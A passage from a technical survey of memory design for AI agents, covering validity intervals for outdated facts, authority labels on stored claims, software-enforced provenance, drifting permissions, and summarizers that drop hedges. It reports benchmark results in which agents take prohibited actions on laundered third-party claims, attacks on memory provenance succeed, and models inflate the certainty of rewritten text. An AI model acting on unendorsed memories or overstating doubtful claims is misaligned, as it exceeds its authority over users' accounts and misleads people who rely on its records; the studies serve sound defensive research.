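Another option is to give each version its own entry. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that keeps displaced values with their origin and records how the entries relate. One value may replace another or compete with it as an alternative. In the server case, Priya's and Tom's statements could both stay as alternatives until somebody checked the backup.

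### Checking a record with a program

A program that looks for lost qualifiers in ordinary prose has to recognize any way of expressing doubt. With Kwon's format it can look up the fields and apply three rules:

- If the source text hedges, CERTAINTY may not be "asserted".
- If the source text names a speaker, SOURCE may not be empty.
- If the source text dates the claim, AS_OF may not be empty.

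The program rejects a record as malformed if it lacks the fields. For the server note, it should also reject "CERTAINTY: asserted", because the note contains the words "thinks" and "may", and an empty SOURCE line, because the note names Priya.

The check takes little compute because it needs no model call, but it mostly tests whether the fields contain something. "SOURCE: the user" would pass even though it leaves out Priya. The program also still has to find the hedge in the original text, using lists of English words. If the user had written "I wouldn't bet on the March backup", it might miss the hedge and accept "asserted". Kwon considers a confidently wrong value worse than a missing one, but the rules catch the wrong value only when the program recognizes the doubt in the source.

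### Closing an old fact when a new value arrives

An AS_OF date records when a claim held, but the reader model still has to use it. A memory might hold both "incomplete, as of 2 April" and "complete, as of 9 April". Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how well two open-weight models handle such pairs. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and a note that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the prompt held the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the newest statement took the place of an unrelated one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

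The test is probably harder than most real updates, because many of the "newer" facts contradict common knowledge. For example, one changes the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. Even so, the test gives designers good reason to keep outdated versions out of the reader's context.

MemStrata, the system in Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, does this with validity intervals. Each stored fact has a start date and an end date, and the end date stays open for as long as the fact counts as current. The system works as follows:

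1. A model turns a statement into a subject, a relation and a value. "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds" becomes ("the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting", "is", "1800 seconds"). The subject and relation together form the key.
2. A program looks for a current fact with the same key. If it finds one with a different value, it closes the old fact by filling in the end date, links it to its replacement and stores the new one as current. If the value is the same, it treats the statement as a repetition.
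3. When a question arrives, the system searches only current facts and gives the reader model the original sentence behind each one.

A fact f is current at time t if a_f ≤ t < b_f, where a_f is its start and b_f is its end, or ∞ if no end is set. When a new value with the same key arrives at time u, the program sets b_f = u. As long as the program applies updates one at a time, each key has at most one current value. The old value stays in storage, so someone can still look up what the memory held at an earlier date.

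Yadav argues that similarity between sentences cannot show whether a new statement contradicts a stored fact or repeats it. In 98 labelled pairs, statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average embedding similarity of 0.81 to it, compared with 0.80 for statements that repeated it. Changing "1800" to "3600" alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. No similarity threshold identified repetitions with more than 67% precision.

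### How well the closing rule works

Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 pairs of statements that differed only in one value, such as a software version. The newer statement always came second, and nothing in the wording marked it as new. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about the current value. The table compares MemStrata with a store that retrieves both versions by similarity, when the model had to give an answer.

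| What changed | Plain retrieval: correct | MemStrata: correct | Plain retrieval: outdated value | MemStrata: outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and settings in code (30 pairs) | 63% | 93% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values (20) | 65% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions (20) | 85% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Web addresses and parameters of a service (20) | 65% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

The first row adds up to more than 100% because the judging model sometimes accepted an answer that contained the outdated value. When the model could decline to answer, plain retrieval scored 20–43% and MemStrata 95–100%. Much of that larger gap comes from questions that the model declined when it was given both values. Without the closing step, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain retrieval, so this step accounts for the gain.

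MemStrata did no better than plain retrieval on facts that never changed. It scored 82% against 86% on 50 questions about a software project, and both scored 30% on 30 questions about a long dialogue. Retrieval took about 2.1 seconds with either method, while asking a model to re-rank the results took about 18 seconds. On the four sets with changing facts, MemStrata placed between 37% and 54% more tokens in the reader's context than plain retrieval, though the amounts were small (251 against 163 tokens in the largest case). MemStrata needs a model call to produce a key but not to compare keys.

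A follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026), started with 707 records of real software fixes from GitHub. It tested only the 130 (18%) that changed a single value to which the extraction model gave the same key before and after the fix. A template turned each into a sentence such as "The API base path is /api/v1". MemStrata answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 57–59% for two retrieval methods without validity intervals. When the model had to answer, those methods gave the outdated value 36–38% of the time and MemStrata at most 1.5%. The test therefore shows that the rule works on real changes once a system has put them into the right form.

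Ordinary prose often doesn't yield usable keys. On an earlier set with facts in free text, the extractor produced them for only about 44% of the pairs. MemStrata answered 62% correctly, compared with 74% for retrieval with re-ranking. Yadav, who works for the company behind MemStrata, left this set out of the main results but reports it as a limit of the method.

### Deciding that two statements concern the same thing

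Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested the same closing rule in their own system. None of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when every update carried the right key, compared with 70.3% when the store ignored the keys.

They then introduced errors on purpose. When 20% of updates failed to match the earlier entry, 37% of prompts contained an outdated value. When 20% of updates closed the wrong entry, the current value was missing for 22.5% of questions. In the server example, a missed match might leave "the March backup is incomplete" beside "last month's backup is complete". A false match might file "the April backup is complete" under the March backup and close Priya's warning. The false match is worse because the reader model gets no conflicting entries that could prompt a check.

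On rewritten messages, four small language models assigned the right key to at least 98% of updates, compared with 81% for a simple set of rules. Yet the rules gave clean results (the current value, with no outdated one and no other person's) for 78% of questions, compared with only 56–64% for the models. The models sometimes closed the wrong fact, which is the dangerous kind of error, whereas the rules missed many updates but never closed the wrong fact. The rules also had the advantage of a fixed list of the things that could change, which few real systems have.

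Without that list, the method hardly worked. Deng and Sinchaisri's best variants gave the old and new statements the same key for only two of 32 questions about changed facts from the LongMemEval benchmark. All of these variants used models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models might do better.

Updates can also arrive out of order. In these tests, the store treats the last statement to arrive as the newest, but an agent may read Monday's email after Tuesday's. Delivering 30% of the changing facts out of order lowered the share of clean results by 13 points, and sorting by the date stated in each message removed the loss. An AS_OF field could supply that date if the source gave one. According to *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a database that also uses validity intervals, most texts rarely give usable dates. That system discards vague expressions such as "later" and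 relies mainly on the order of documents.

### Changes that share no key

Some updates never mention the fact they change. In an example from *STALE*, a user cycles to work and later says they have broken a leg. The old memory is now a bad basis for planning next week's commute, but "commute" and "leg" have different keys, so MemStrata's rule would leave the memory open. Models reading the whole conversation also had trouble with such cases, and the best one tested answered 55.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The equivalent for the server note would be a message that Priya has left the company, which means nobody can meet the condition as written.

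The condition is also a poor fit for validity intervals. The instruction "Don't delete the old server until she confirms" expires when she confirms, but the statement reporting her confirmation has a different subject from the instruction. MemStrata's extraction prompt also rejects preferences and decisions, so the system would probably store the instruction as ordinary text and never mark it as expired.

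A hedged update causes the opposite problem. Suppose the memory records "the March backup is complete" because somebody checked, and the user then passes on Priya's doubt. If the extractor reduces her remark to the value "incomplete", the rule closes the checked fact and makes "incomplete" the current value, because it compares keys and values but not certainty. A rumour that Alice is an admin could replace her verified clearance in the same way. MemStrata's tests contain only unhedged statements, so they don't measure this risk.

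To prevent such a replacement, the program would have to compare source and certainty before it closes anything. *TOKI* (2026) defines a record that makes this possible by storing each fact with its provenance, a degree of confidence, the period when it was true and the period when the system held it. A designer could then require the program to keep both a hedged claim and a confirmed one until someone settles the question.

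## Labels that state what a memory may authorize

An authority label is metadata stating which later uses a memory may justify, given who or what it came from. Without one, the reader model has to decide whether a record marked "SOURCE: Priya" and "CERTAINTY: hedged" is enough to justify deleting a server. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench.

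### Two histories that become one memory

In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks an airline's agent about the cancellation policy and mentions that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the other version, the user asks only about the policy. The tool that the agent calls returns the policy, along with a remark that a third-party report gives the user's home city as Asterhaven. A writer model can turn either history into the same memory:

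> The user's home city is Asterhaven.

Suppose the user later requests something that depends on their home city. The agent may use the stored city if the user supplied it, but should ask if it came from a stranger's report. The memory no longer shows who supplied it. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse. The writer model keeps the claim but drops the source, which limited what an agent may do with the claim. This is a problem even if the stranger's report is true, because the user never made the claim.

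The benchmark uses three labels:

- *Authorized* memories come from the user's own words or explicit endorsement, and can support facts about the user, preferences, decisions and instructions.
- *Attested* memories record what a source asserted, but cannot establish what the user wants.
- *Unendorsed* memories can serve as background, but cannot supply a value for a protected action until the user confirms it.

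A fixed policy assigns the label by role. A user's statement is authorized, an assistant's is attested, and anything from a tool is unendorsed.

Zhan and colleagues started from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecoms companies, some of them synthetic. They added seven kinds of claim to each to make 350 pairs of histories, and the two histories in a pair differ only in who makes the claim. With one kind of claim, a third party's report could turn into a fact about the user. With others, a procedure from an outside document could become a standing rule, or an assistant's suggestion could become the user's decision. A later request leaves out the claimed value, so the agent has to take it from memory. The same tool call is correct after one history and prohibited after the other, and a program checks the tool and every argument.

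### Few upgrades can mean few memories

Zhan and colleagues tested the writing step by combining seven writer models with seven memory prompts. They adapted five of the prompts from mem0, LangMem, Letta and Graphiti (the software behind Zep), so the results apply to those prompts, not the complete products. A judging model counted an "upgrade" when the writer model removed the limiting wording from a claim the user had never made but kept the claim itself.

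Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in 17.8% of cases on average. In the remaining combination, GPT-5.5 with a mem0 prompt, the model stored none of the 350 claims, so it had nothing to upgrade.

Omission also explains much of the low average upgrade rate. The writers left out 74.0% of these claims and kept only 8.2% with their limits intact, so they upgraded about two thirds of the claims they stored. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate, 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the claims. When a prompt marked the claim as something to store, GPT-5.5's upgrade rate rose from 6.9% to 44.9%, and the rate across all seven models rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve sources lowered that rate to 9.9%.

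A writer that omits most outside claims protects the agent from misusing them but also loses useful ones, and these writers dropped 38.5% of the claims that users made themselves. They also did worst with some of the riskier material, turning third-party reports into plain facts about the user in 39.1% of cases and outside procedures into standing rules in 34.2%. A wrongly stored rule is riskier than a wrong home city because it can affect many later tasks rather than a few.

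### What agents did with each version

Zhan and colleagues then skipped the writing step and gave seven models several versions of the memory directly. The table shows how often the agents took the prohibited action when the user had not made the claim, and how often they completed the task when the user had made it.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
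| No memory | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, always labelled unendorsed | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When agents received only the claim, the two rates had to be almost equal, because the text was the same in both cases. The size of the rates is more informative than the gap between them, because agents acted on a claim with no source 50.3% of the time, almost as often as they completed authorized tasks with correct labels (53.9%). That completion rate was low partly because a single wrong argument counted as failure.

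Stating the source in words cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 48.3% to 19.4% when they were based on an outside suggestion about the user's preferences, but only from 58.9% to 54.0% when they were based on an outside procedure. An agent that reads "a document recommends this procedure" may reasonably treat it as a procedure to follow.

Correct labels made a much larger difference, even when the text gave no source. Unauthorized actions fell below 2% on six of the seven models. But a label in the prompt is only text, which a model can disregard, and GPT-5.4 mini still took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases, or 13.4% when the text also gave the source.

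The "attested" label was the weakest. When an assistant's suggestion carried it, agents still treated the suggestion as the user's decision in 17.7% of cases, compared with about 4% for all claims labelled "unendorsed". When claims had no label, agents acted on the assistant's suggestions most often, which accounts for part of the gap. The labels' definitions may also contribute. The definition of "unendorsed" rules out using the claim in a protected action, while the definition of "attested" only rules out inferring what the user wants, so the model must work out whether it can use the claim in such an action.

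### Why a label can work when a warning tag fails

In Kwon's experiments, an "unverified" tag often left an agent's decisions unchanged. The tag describes the memory but leaves the model to infer what it should do. The AuthMem-Bench labels are just as short, but the prompt first states what each one permits. The agent's general instructions also tell it not to guess missing values and to ask a question when it lacks grounds to act.

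One of Kwon's smaller tests suggests that some models fail at this inference. When Qwen 2.5 72B only had to answer a question from a remembered value, the tag cut its confident wrong answers from 75% to 0% over 16 questions. The model could evidently respond to the tag, but in the access task it ignored the tag and obeyed only the "do not trust" instruction, which stated explicitly what to do.

In AuthMem-Bench's tests on the same models and tasks, the general warning that memory may be distorted or unreliable roughly halved both unauthorized and authorized actions. Labelling every memory "unendorsed", with the rule attached, cut both to 5.1%. The stated rule therefore restrained the agents more than the warning did, but they could tell memories apart only when the labels varied with the source, because a correct label restores information the text had lost about whether the user made the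 claim.

We don't know how much the rule itself contributed, because none of the conditions used a label without its rule. The models are also mostly newer than Kwon's, and supplying an argument for a tool call differs from judging an access request. *ZoneClaw* (2026) offers a little independent support. Its OpenClaw-style agent followed a convention planted in its memory in 14 of 30 tasks. When the memory also contained a policy limiting unrequested additions, the agent followed the convention in 4 of 30.

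### Assigning the labels automatically

The correct labels in these tests came from the people who built the benchmark. A deployed system has to work them out, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete pipeline:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the conversation and writes up to 16 memories.
2. Qwen3.7-Max receives the numbered conversation and the finished memories. For each memory, it picks the one message that most directly establishes the whole claim. It cannot edit the memories or choose a label.
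3. A program looks up whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool, and assigns the label.
4. The system stores the label with the memory.
5. When a later request arrives, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the rules and all the labelled memories, and either calls a tool or asks a question.

In the Asterhaven example, Qwen3.7-Max would point to the tool result as the memory's source, and the program would label the memory "unendorsed" even if its text read as a plain fact. The label is attached before the request to act, so the agent never has to infer the source from the text.

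Without labels, the pipeline took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With predicted labels it never did, and the share of authorized tasks it completed barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. On the 70 pairs not used for model selection, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 0 and completed tasks stayed at 20. All 350 pairs derive from only 50 conversations, so the true rate of unauthorized actions with labels could be as high as about 7%. Zhan and colleagues also chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had followed labels well in validation, and GPT-5.4 mini would probably have done worse.

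The low completion rate mostly reflects other weaknesses. The writer left out the user's own statement in 94 of the 350 authorized cases, which labels cannot fix. Even when the statement was included, the agent completed only about 55% of the tasks.

The predicted labels matched a reference set on 98.7% of 4,453 memories. Another language model produced the reference labels, and about 80% of them were "authorized", so labelling every memory that way would have scored about 80%. The pipeline gave the "authorized" label to 22 of the 879 memories that should have been unendorsed (2.5%) and to 4 of the 19 that should have been attested. None of these errors led to a prohibited action in the test, but an error rate of 2.5% could matter in a large store.

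Labelling takes one extra model call per conversation, which used about 6,500 tokens on average in the test. The same writer and prompt used about 8,000 tokens per conversation in the separate writing test, so labelling increases the tokens used for writing by roughly 80%. Most of the extra tokens come from rereading the conversation. A system could avoid rereading it by having the writer record a message number with each memory, as An's extractor does, though neither paper tests labels assigned this way. When the agent reads the memories, its context grows by one set of rules and a word or two per memory.

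### The policy behind the labels

All of these results assume the role policy, which is crude. Zhan and colleagues illustrate attested information with a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. Yet the policy they tested would label that output "unendorsed" and count an assistant's own assertion about the calendar as attested. They say a deployment could give approved tools a separate label, but they didn't test this.

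The benchmark doesn't measure how much this strictness would hinder an agent in practice. In every task that the agent is supposed to complete, the user supplies the value, so labelling all tool output "unendorsed" never lowers the score. But a working agent constantly relies on stored values from reliable tools, such as order numbers, file locations and test results. If the user had to confirm each one before a protected action, they would soon approve them without reading.

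The policy also gives users' statements too much authority. If the user says that Alice has become an admin, the policy labels the remark "authorized", however casual or outdated it is. It would label a clearance that the agent had looked up in the company's identity directory "unendorsed". For access control, the directory should have more authority than the remark. Zhan and colleagues intend the label to indicate permission, not truth, and they say that it doesn't override other checks on an action. A system would therefore still need to record certainty and date separately.

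The server note poses another problem because the user has authorized Priya to lift the restriction. If she emails "the March backup is complete", the policy labels her message "unendorsed" because it arrives through a tool. The agent would then have to ask the user, who had already told it to wait for Priya's confirmation. A better policy would let the user's instruction give authority to Priya's confirmation for this one decision, but not to an email from anyone else.

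*SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes finer labels that could come closer to this. Each claim has a kind, an authority and a scope, and an outside source's statement remains usable for whatever that source can support. With these labels, a backup tool's report could serve as evidence of whether the March backup is complete, but not as permission to delete anything.

A system also needs a rule for memories that draw on several sources. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs, and it gives tool output the lowest level, which the agent may read but not act on. A compaction summary usually draws on both user messages and tool output, so the whole summary would fall to that level, including user instructions such as "don't delete the old server". Zhan and colleagues tried a similar rule in their pipeline, giving each memory the most restrictive label found anywhere in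 the conversation, and found that it blocked all authorized actions as well as all unauthorized ones.

It is less damaging to apply the rule to individual claims, as Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, do. For a claim q, they require

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o supports q }

where each o is an observation, such as a message or a web page. The user's instruction about the server would keep the user's authority even if the same summary contained hours of logs. A sentence that merged the instruction with a detail from the logs would still drop to the lower level, which is a reason to keep stored claims short and separate.

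### Labels that software enforces

In AuthMem-Bench, the model reads the label and decides whether to follow it. Xu and colleagues have a program make that decision instead. The platform records where each observation came from and whether the user confirmed it, in fields the writer model cannot change. Before a tool call runs, the program finds the memories that supplied the call's arguments and uses the lowest authority among them. Reading a page requires little authority, but a purchase or a deletion requires the user's recorded confirmation.

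This program blocked every unauthorized high-risk action in the tests, largely by design, since only the legitimate actions had a recorded confirmation. The test without the program is more informative. Memories in that version named their sources in readable text, yet 96.7% of attacks succeeded on synthetic cases with memories from a small Qwen model.

Enforcement depends on the platform's records being complete and accurate. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source information, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The program also has to identify risky tool calls correctly, and wrongly marking 10% of them as low-risk let through 11.2% of attacks.

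*PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter way to grant authority to tool output, in which the user sees the exact text and must accept it for one particular tool. Accepting an address for a calendar entry would not allow the agent to send email to it. This gives each approval a clear meaning, but the user must answer more prompts.

### Permissions that change

AuthMem-Bench tests a single write, and no permission changes afterwards. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests memories that a model has to update as people grant, narrow and withdraw permissions. In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer model adds refreshments to the stored permission,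 although no approver has agreed to them.

The memories were structured records that named their sources. When the writer saw the whole history at once, agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests. When the writer updated the records session by session, agents carried out 27.7%, compared with 14.9% for free-text notes updated the same way. Fields for source and scope evidently don't keep a permission accurate through repeated rewriting. Once a record contained a false permission, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials, so following labels faithfully doesn't protect against a wrong label.

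Cerruti and colleagues also tried a filter that deleted any record citing someone who could not grant permission. Across all requests, it cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because it also deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague alongside the approver. The filter could not catch records that cited the right person but misstated what they had allowed. For example, "Delete the old server after the backup", with the user as its source, would pass it.

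Rebuilding the records from the full history every three sessions worked better. Agents then carried out 4.3% of unauthorized requests and 96.0% of legitimate ones, but the writer read up to three times as many tokens. The benefit can wear off quickly. In a small purchasing test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

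## Prompting and training summarizers to preserve certainty

Registers, labelled fields and extracted facts all depend on a model to write them, and that model can drop a "may" before the format can preserve it. The simplest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt asking the model to keep qualifiers. A more ambitious one is to train the model to keep them. To judge either remedy, researchers first need to measure how much a rewrite changes a text's certainty.

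### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues call such a change certainty distortion. Let c(x) stand for how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model turns an original text x_o into a rewrite x_M, the change is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

so a positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The certainty distortion (CD) of a set of rewrites is the share in which the certainty changed at all:

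CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

The measure concerns wording, not truth, so "The March backup is incomplete" distorts what Priya thought even if the backup turns out to be incomplete.

Scoring the certainty c(x) of one text at a time works badly. An older model trained for this purpose gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to the same sentence with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore have GPT-5.4 mini compare the certainty of the two texts, which are labelled Text A and Text B with no indication of which is the original. The model reasons about the wording of each and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text by different amounts, the weaker answer is used. If they favour opposite texts, the pair is treated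 as unchanged in certainty.

To validate this judge, they had 129 people compare the texts in 240 pairs. People agree only weakly on such questions, so they tested the judge against the average answer and found a rank correlation of 0.47. A typical person's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge is therefore at least as good as a single human annotator, though single annotators aren't very reliable.

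Another test used pairs that other models had made by editing scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each kind. An early version of the judge recognized 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs that were meant to be equal (nine increases and four decreases). Some of those pairs may really have differed slightly, but part of the distortion that the judge reports is probably noise.

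### How often models change the certainty

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a set chosen for its uncertain wording. They kept most prompts short to imitate everyday use. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, in plain language |
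|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes were slight. Counting only the "clearly" answers lowers the range for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4–16%. The news prompt also included an instruction to write as a *New York Times* journalist, which invites confident language. The journalists who covered these papers changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases by the same measure, although they wrote under different conditions.

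Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally in the scientific tasks and lowered it more often in the medical ones.

The averages also understate how often models make hedged statements more certain. Among the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty in 50–75% of cases. For the least certain X-ray sentences, the figure was about 25–30%. Shortening explains part of this, because dropping a hedge makes a sentence shorter. But several models still raised the certainty about half the time in news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

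Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, well below Haiku's 74.8%, but GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

A test on 500 scientific abstracts is closer to compaction than tests on single sentences, because compaction covers long texts. The models paraphrased each abstract or summarized it in one sentence, and the judge matched each claim to its counterpart before comparing them. Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For whole X-ray findings, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human readers and describe these results as initial evidence.

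### Five rewrites in a row

Belem and colleagues imitated repeated compaction by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and compared every version with the original text. Nearly all of the change in the scientific findings happened in the first paraphrase, but certainty kept rising in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share in which it had lowered certainty stayed about the same.

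One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Later versions said that they "may be present" and then that they "are present". The server note could drift in the same way, from "may be incomplete" to "appears incomplete" to "is incomplete". Each change is small enough that someone comparing a summary only with the previous one might accept it.

It isn't clear which pattern an agent's notes would follow. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, so the models had more to weaken, but the two sets differ in many other ways. The models in the chain also weren't told to shorten the text. In a chain of real compactions, some hedges would be lost because the model cut them, and others because it reworded claims to sound more certain.

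### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues then added up to three instructions to the scientific prompts, each on top of the one before:

1. "Preserve semantics of the original text."
2. "Do not hallucinate."
3. "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

With all three instructions, the average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. In paraphrasing, the two general instructions reduced the share of rewrites that sounded more certain only from 26.7% to 24.6%, and adding the one about certainty reduced it to 19.4%. Rewrites still gained certainty more often than they lost it under the general instructions, but the two became about equally common once the certainty instruction was added. Asking a summarizer only to be accurate, or not to make things up, is therefore unlikely to stop it from overstating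 doubtful claims.

Balance is of limited use in a memory, however, because understating one remark doesn't make up for overstating another, and around 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. The experiment never used the third instruction without the other two, so the effect of that instruction alone is unknown.

Models usually choose each token partly at random. Greedy decoding, a common setting that makes output more repeatable, always takes the most probable token instead. It increased distortion by 9–20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. This may be because the confident phrase is often the most probable one, so random choice sometimes preserves a hedge. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

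### Instructions written for memory

Kwon tested an instruction for the step where a model turns conversation into stored facts. The default prompt asked for durable facts, written as short standalone statements "that a later agent can rely on", which leaves little room for doubt. The revised prompt told the model to keep the hedge in the stored statement if a claim was hedged, casual, attributed or unverified, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

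When the input was hearsay about Alice's clearance, wrong grants by the access-control agent fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Both rates changed by 35 percentage points, so the agent apparently escalated cases in which it had previously granted access. The writer model thus preserved the doubt in the hearsay without dropping the claim, which remained in the stored facts in all five trials. When the input was a confident statement from an authoritative source, the model added no doubt, and the agent made no wrong grants or needless escalations.

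The test is small, and it resembles the prompt, which gives "rumor" and "a user mentioned" as examples of what to keep. The model still removed the hedge from some phrasings, and it might do worse with doubts worded differently, such as "I wouldn't bet on the March backup". Some hedges don't help even when they survive, since most of Kwon's agents had treated "reportedly" as a plain fact. Kwon therefore advises storing a tentative sentence ("Alice may be an admin") instead of a confident sentence with a marker attached.

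Zhan and colleagues give better evidence on what to write in such a prompt, because they tested nine prompts on seven models. The next table shows how often stored claims had lost the wording that limited them, such as "a third-party report says". It counts only the claims that the writers stored, because a writer can keep its upgrade rate low by storing little.

| Prompt | What it says about source or doubt | Outside claims stored | Share of these that lost their limits |
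|---|---|---|---|
| mem0-inspired | Don't add provenance metadata | 17% | 96% |
| mem0 classic | Nothing specific | 8% | 95% |
| Neutral control | Nothing specific | 25% | 85% |
| Letta | Nothing specific | 30% | 73% |
| Graphiti | Don't append comments on confidence | 33% | 72% |
| mem0 additive | Attribute correctly; preserve qualifiers | 34% | 50% |
| LangMem | Caveat uncertain or reported information | 34% | 47% |
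| Neutral control, claim marked for storage | Nothing specific | 84% | 67% |
| The same, with source instruction | Distinguish each kind of source | 83% | 12% |

The two ordinary prompts that ask for attribution or caveats did best among the first seven, but still lost the limits about half the time. The seven prompts also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The last two rows are a controlled comparison. Both prompts put tags around one claim and required the writer to store it, but only one included an instruction about sources. Under that instruction, the writer had to distinguish among the user's own statements and decisions, an assistant's suggestions, information from tools or third parties, and anything still in doubt. The writer also could not record anything from an assistant, tool or third party as an unqualified fact about the user unless the conversation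 showed that the user had endorsed it. The instruction reduced upgrades from 55.8% to 9.9%. Writers given the instruction stored almost as many outside claims as those without it, and kept 98.6% of the claims that users had made themselves.

The effect of the source instruction varied between models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of the outside claims and GPT-5.5 upgraded 2.3%, but GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%. Developers often use a small model to write memories to save money, and this result is a reason to test the instruction on that model before relying on it.

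Better text is also only half of the job, because Zhan's agents often acted on outside claims even when the text named the source.

### What the more effective instructions have in common

Kwon's and Zhan's instructions describe what a qualifier looks like and which rewrite is forbidden. With "Preserve the degree of certainty", the model has to work out both, which may be why that instruction had a smaller effect. But the sizes of the effects can't be compared directly, because Belem's judge counts slight shifts in tone, whereas the other two studies count lost attributions and wrong decisions.

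Neither memory instruction mentions the event that ends a restriction. A writer could follow Zhan's prompt faithfully and store "The user said not to delete the old server", which names the right source but omits "until she confirms". A designer could add a line requiring the writer to keep any condition or end point in the same sentence as the instruction it limits, but none of these studies tests such a line.

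Kwon's instruction adds only about 40 words to the prompt and Zhan's about 70, and neither needs another model call. The memory also gets longer, because it keeps words that would otherwise be cut.

### Wording a claim and finding it

An instruction about wording helps only if the summarizer includes the claim. In Zhan's controlled comparison, tags marked the sentence, which kept the claim from being left out, but real conversations have no such tags.

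In compaction experiments by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept less than 40% of the constraints in chat histories even when the prompt specifically asked for them, while a separate register kept 90.3%.

The difference probably comes from how much text each model has to search. The small model behind the register reads one user message at a time, whereas the compaction model has to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens while also summarizing everything else. The results for the two standard prompts fit this explanation. With gpt-oss-120b, retention in the tool-use and research histories was an average of 14.5 points higher with the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, than with the Anthropic prompt. Retention did not improve in the chat histories, which have far more user messages.

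So an instruction to keep qualifiers suits a memory write, where the model reads a short exchange containing the remark. When a whole session is compacted, it is better to pick out the important remarks first and then tell the model how to word them. The model would then receive the server note as a single short message and have little else to process.

### What training rewards at present

Prompts work against habits a model acquired in training, some of which may favour certainty. Belem and colleagues discuss earlier research on question answering in which models became biased towards words that strengthen a claim after being trained on human preferences. In that research, human raters penalized expressions of uncertainty, as did the reward models, which learn to imitate such ratings and score a model's answers during training. If the same bias carries over to rewriting, ordinary training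 would teach a summarizer to drop hedges.

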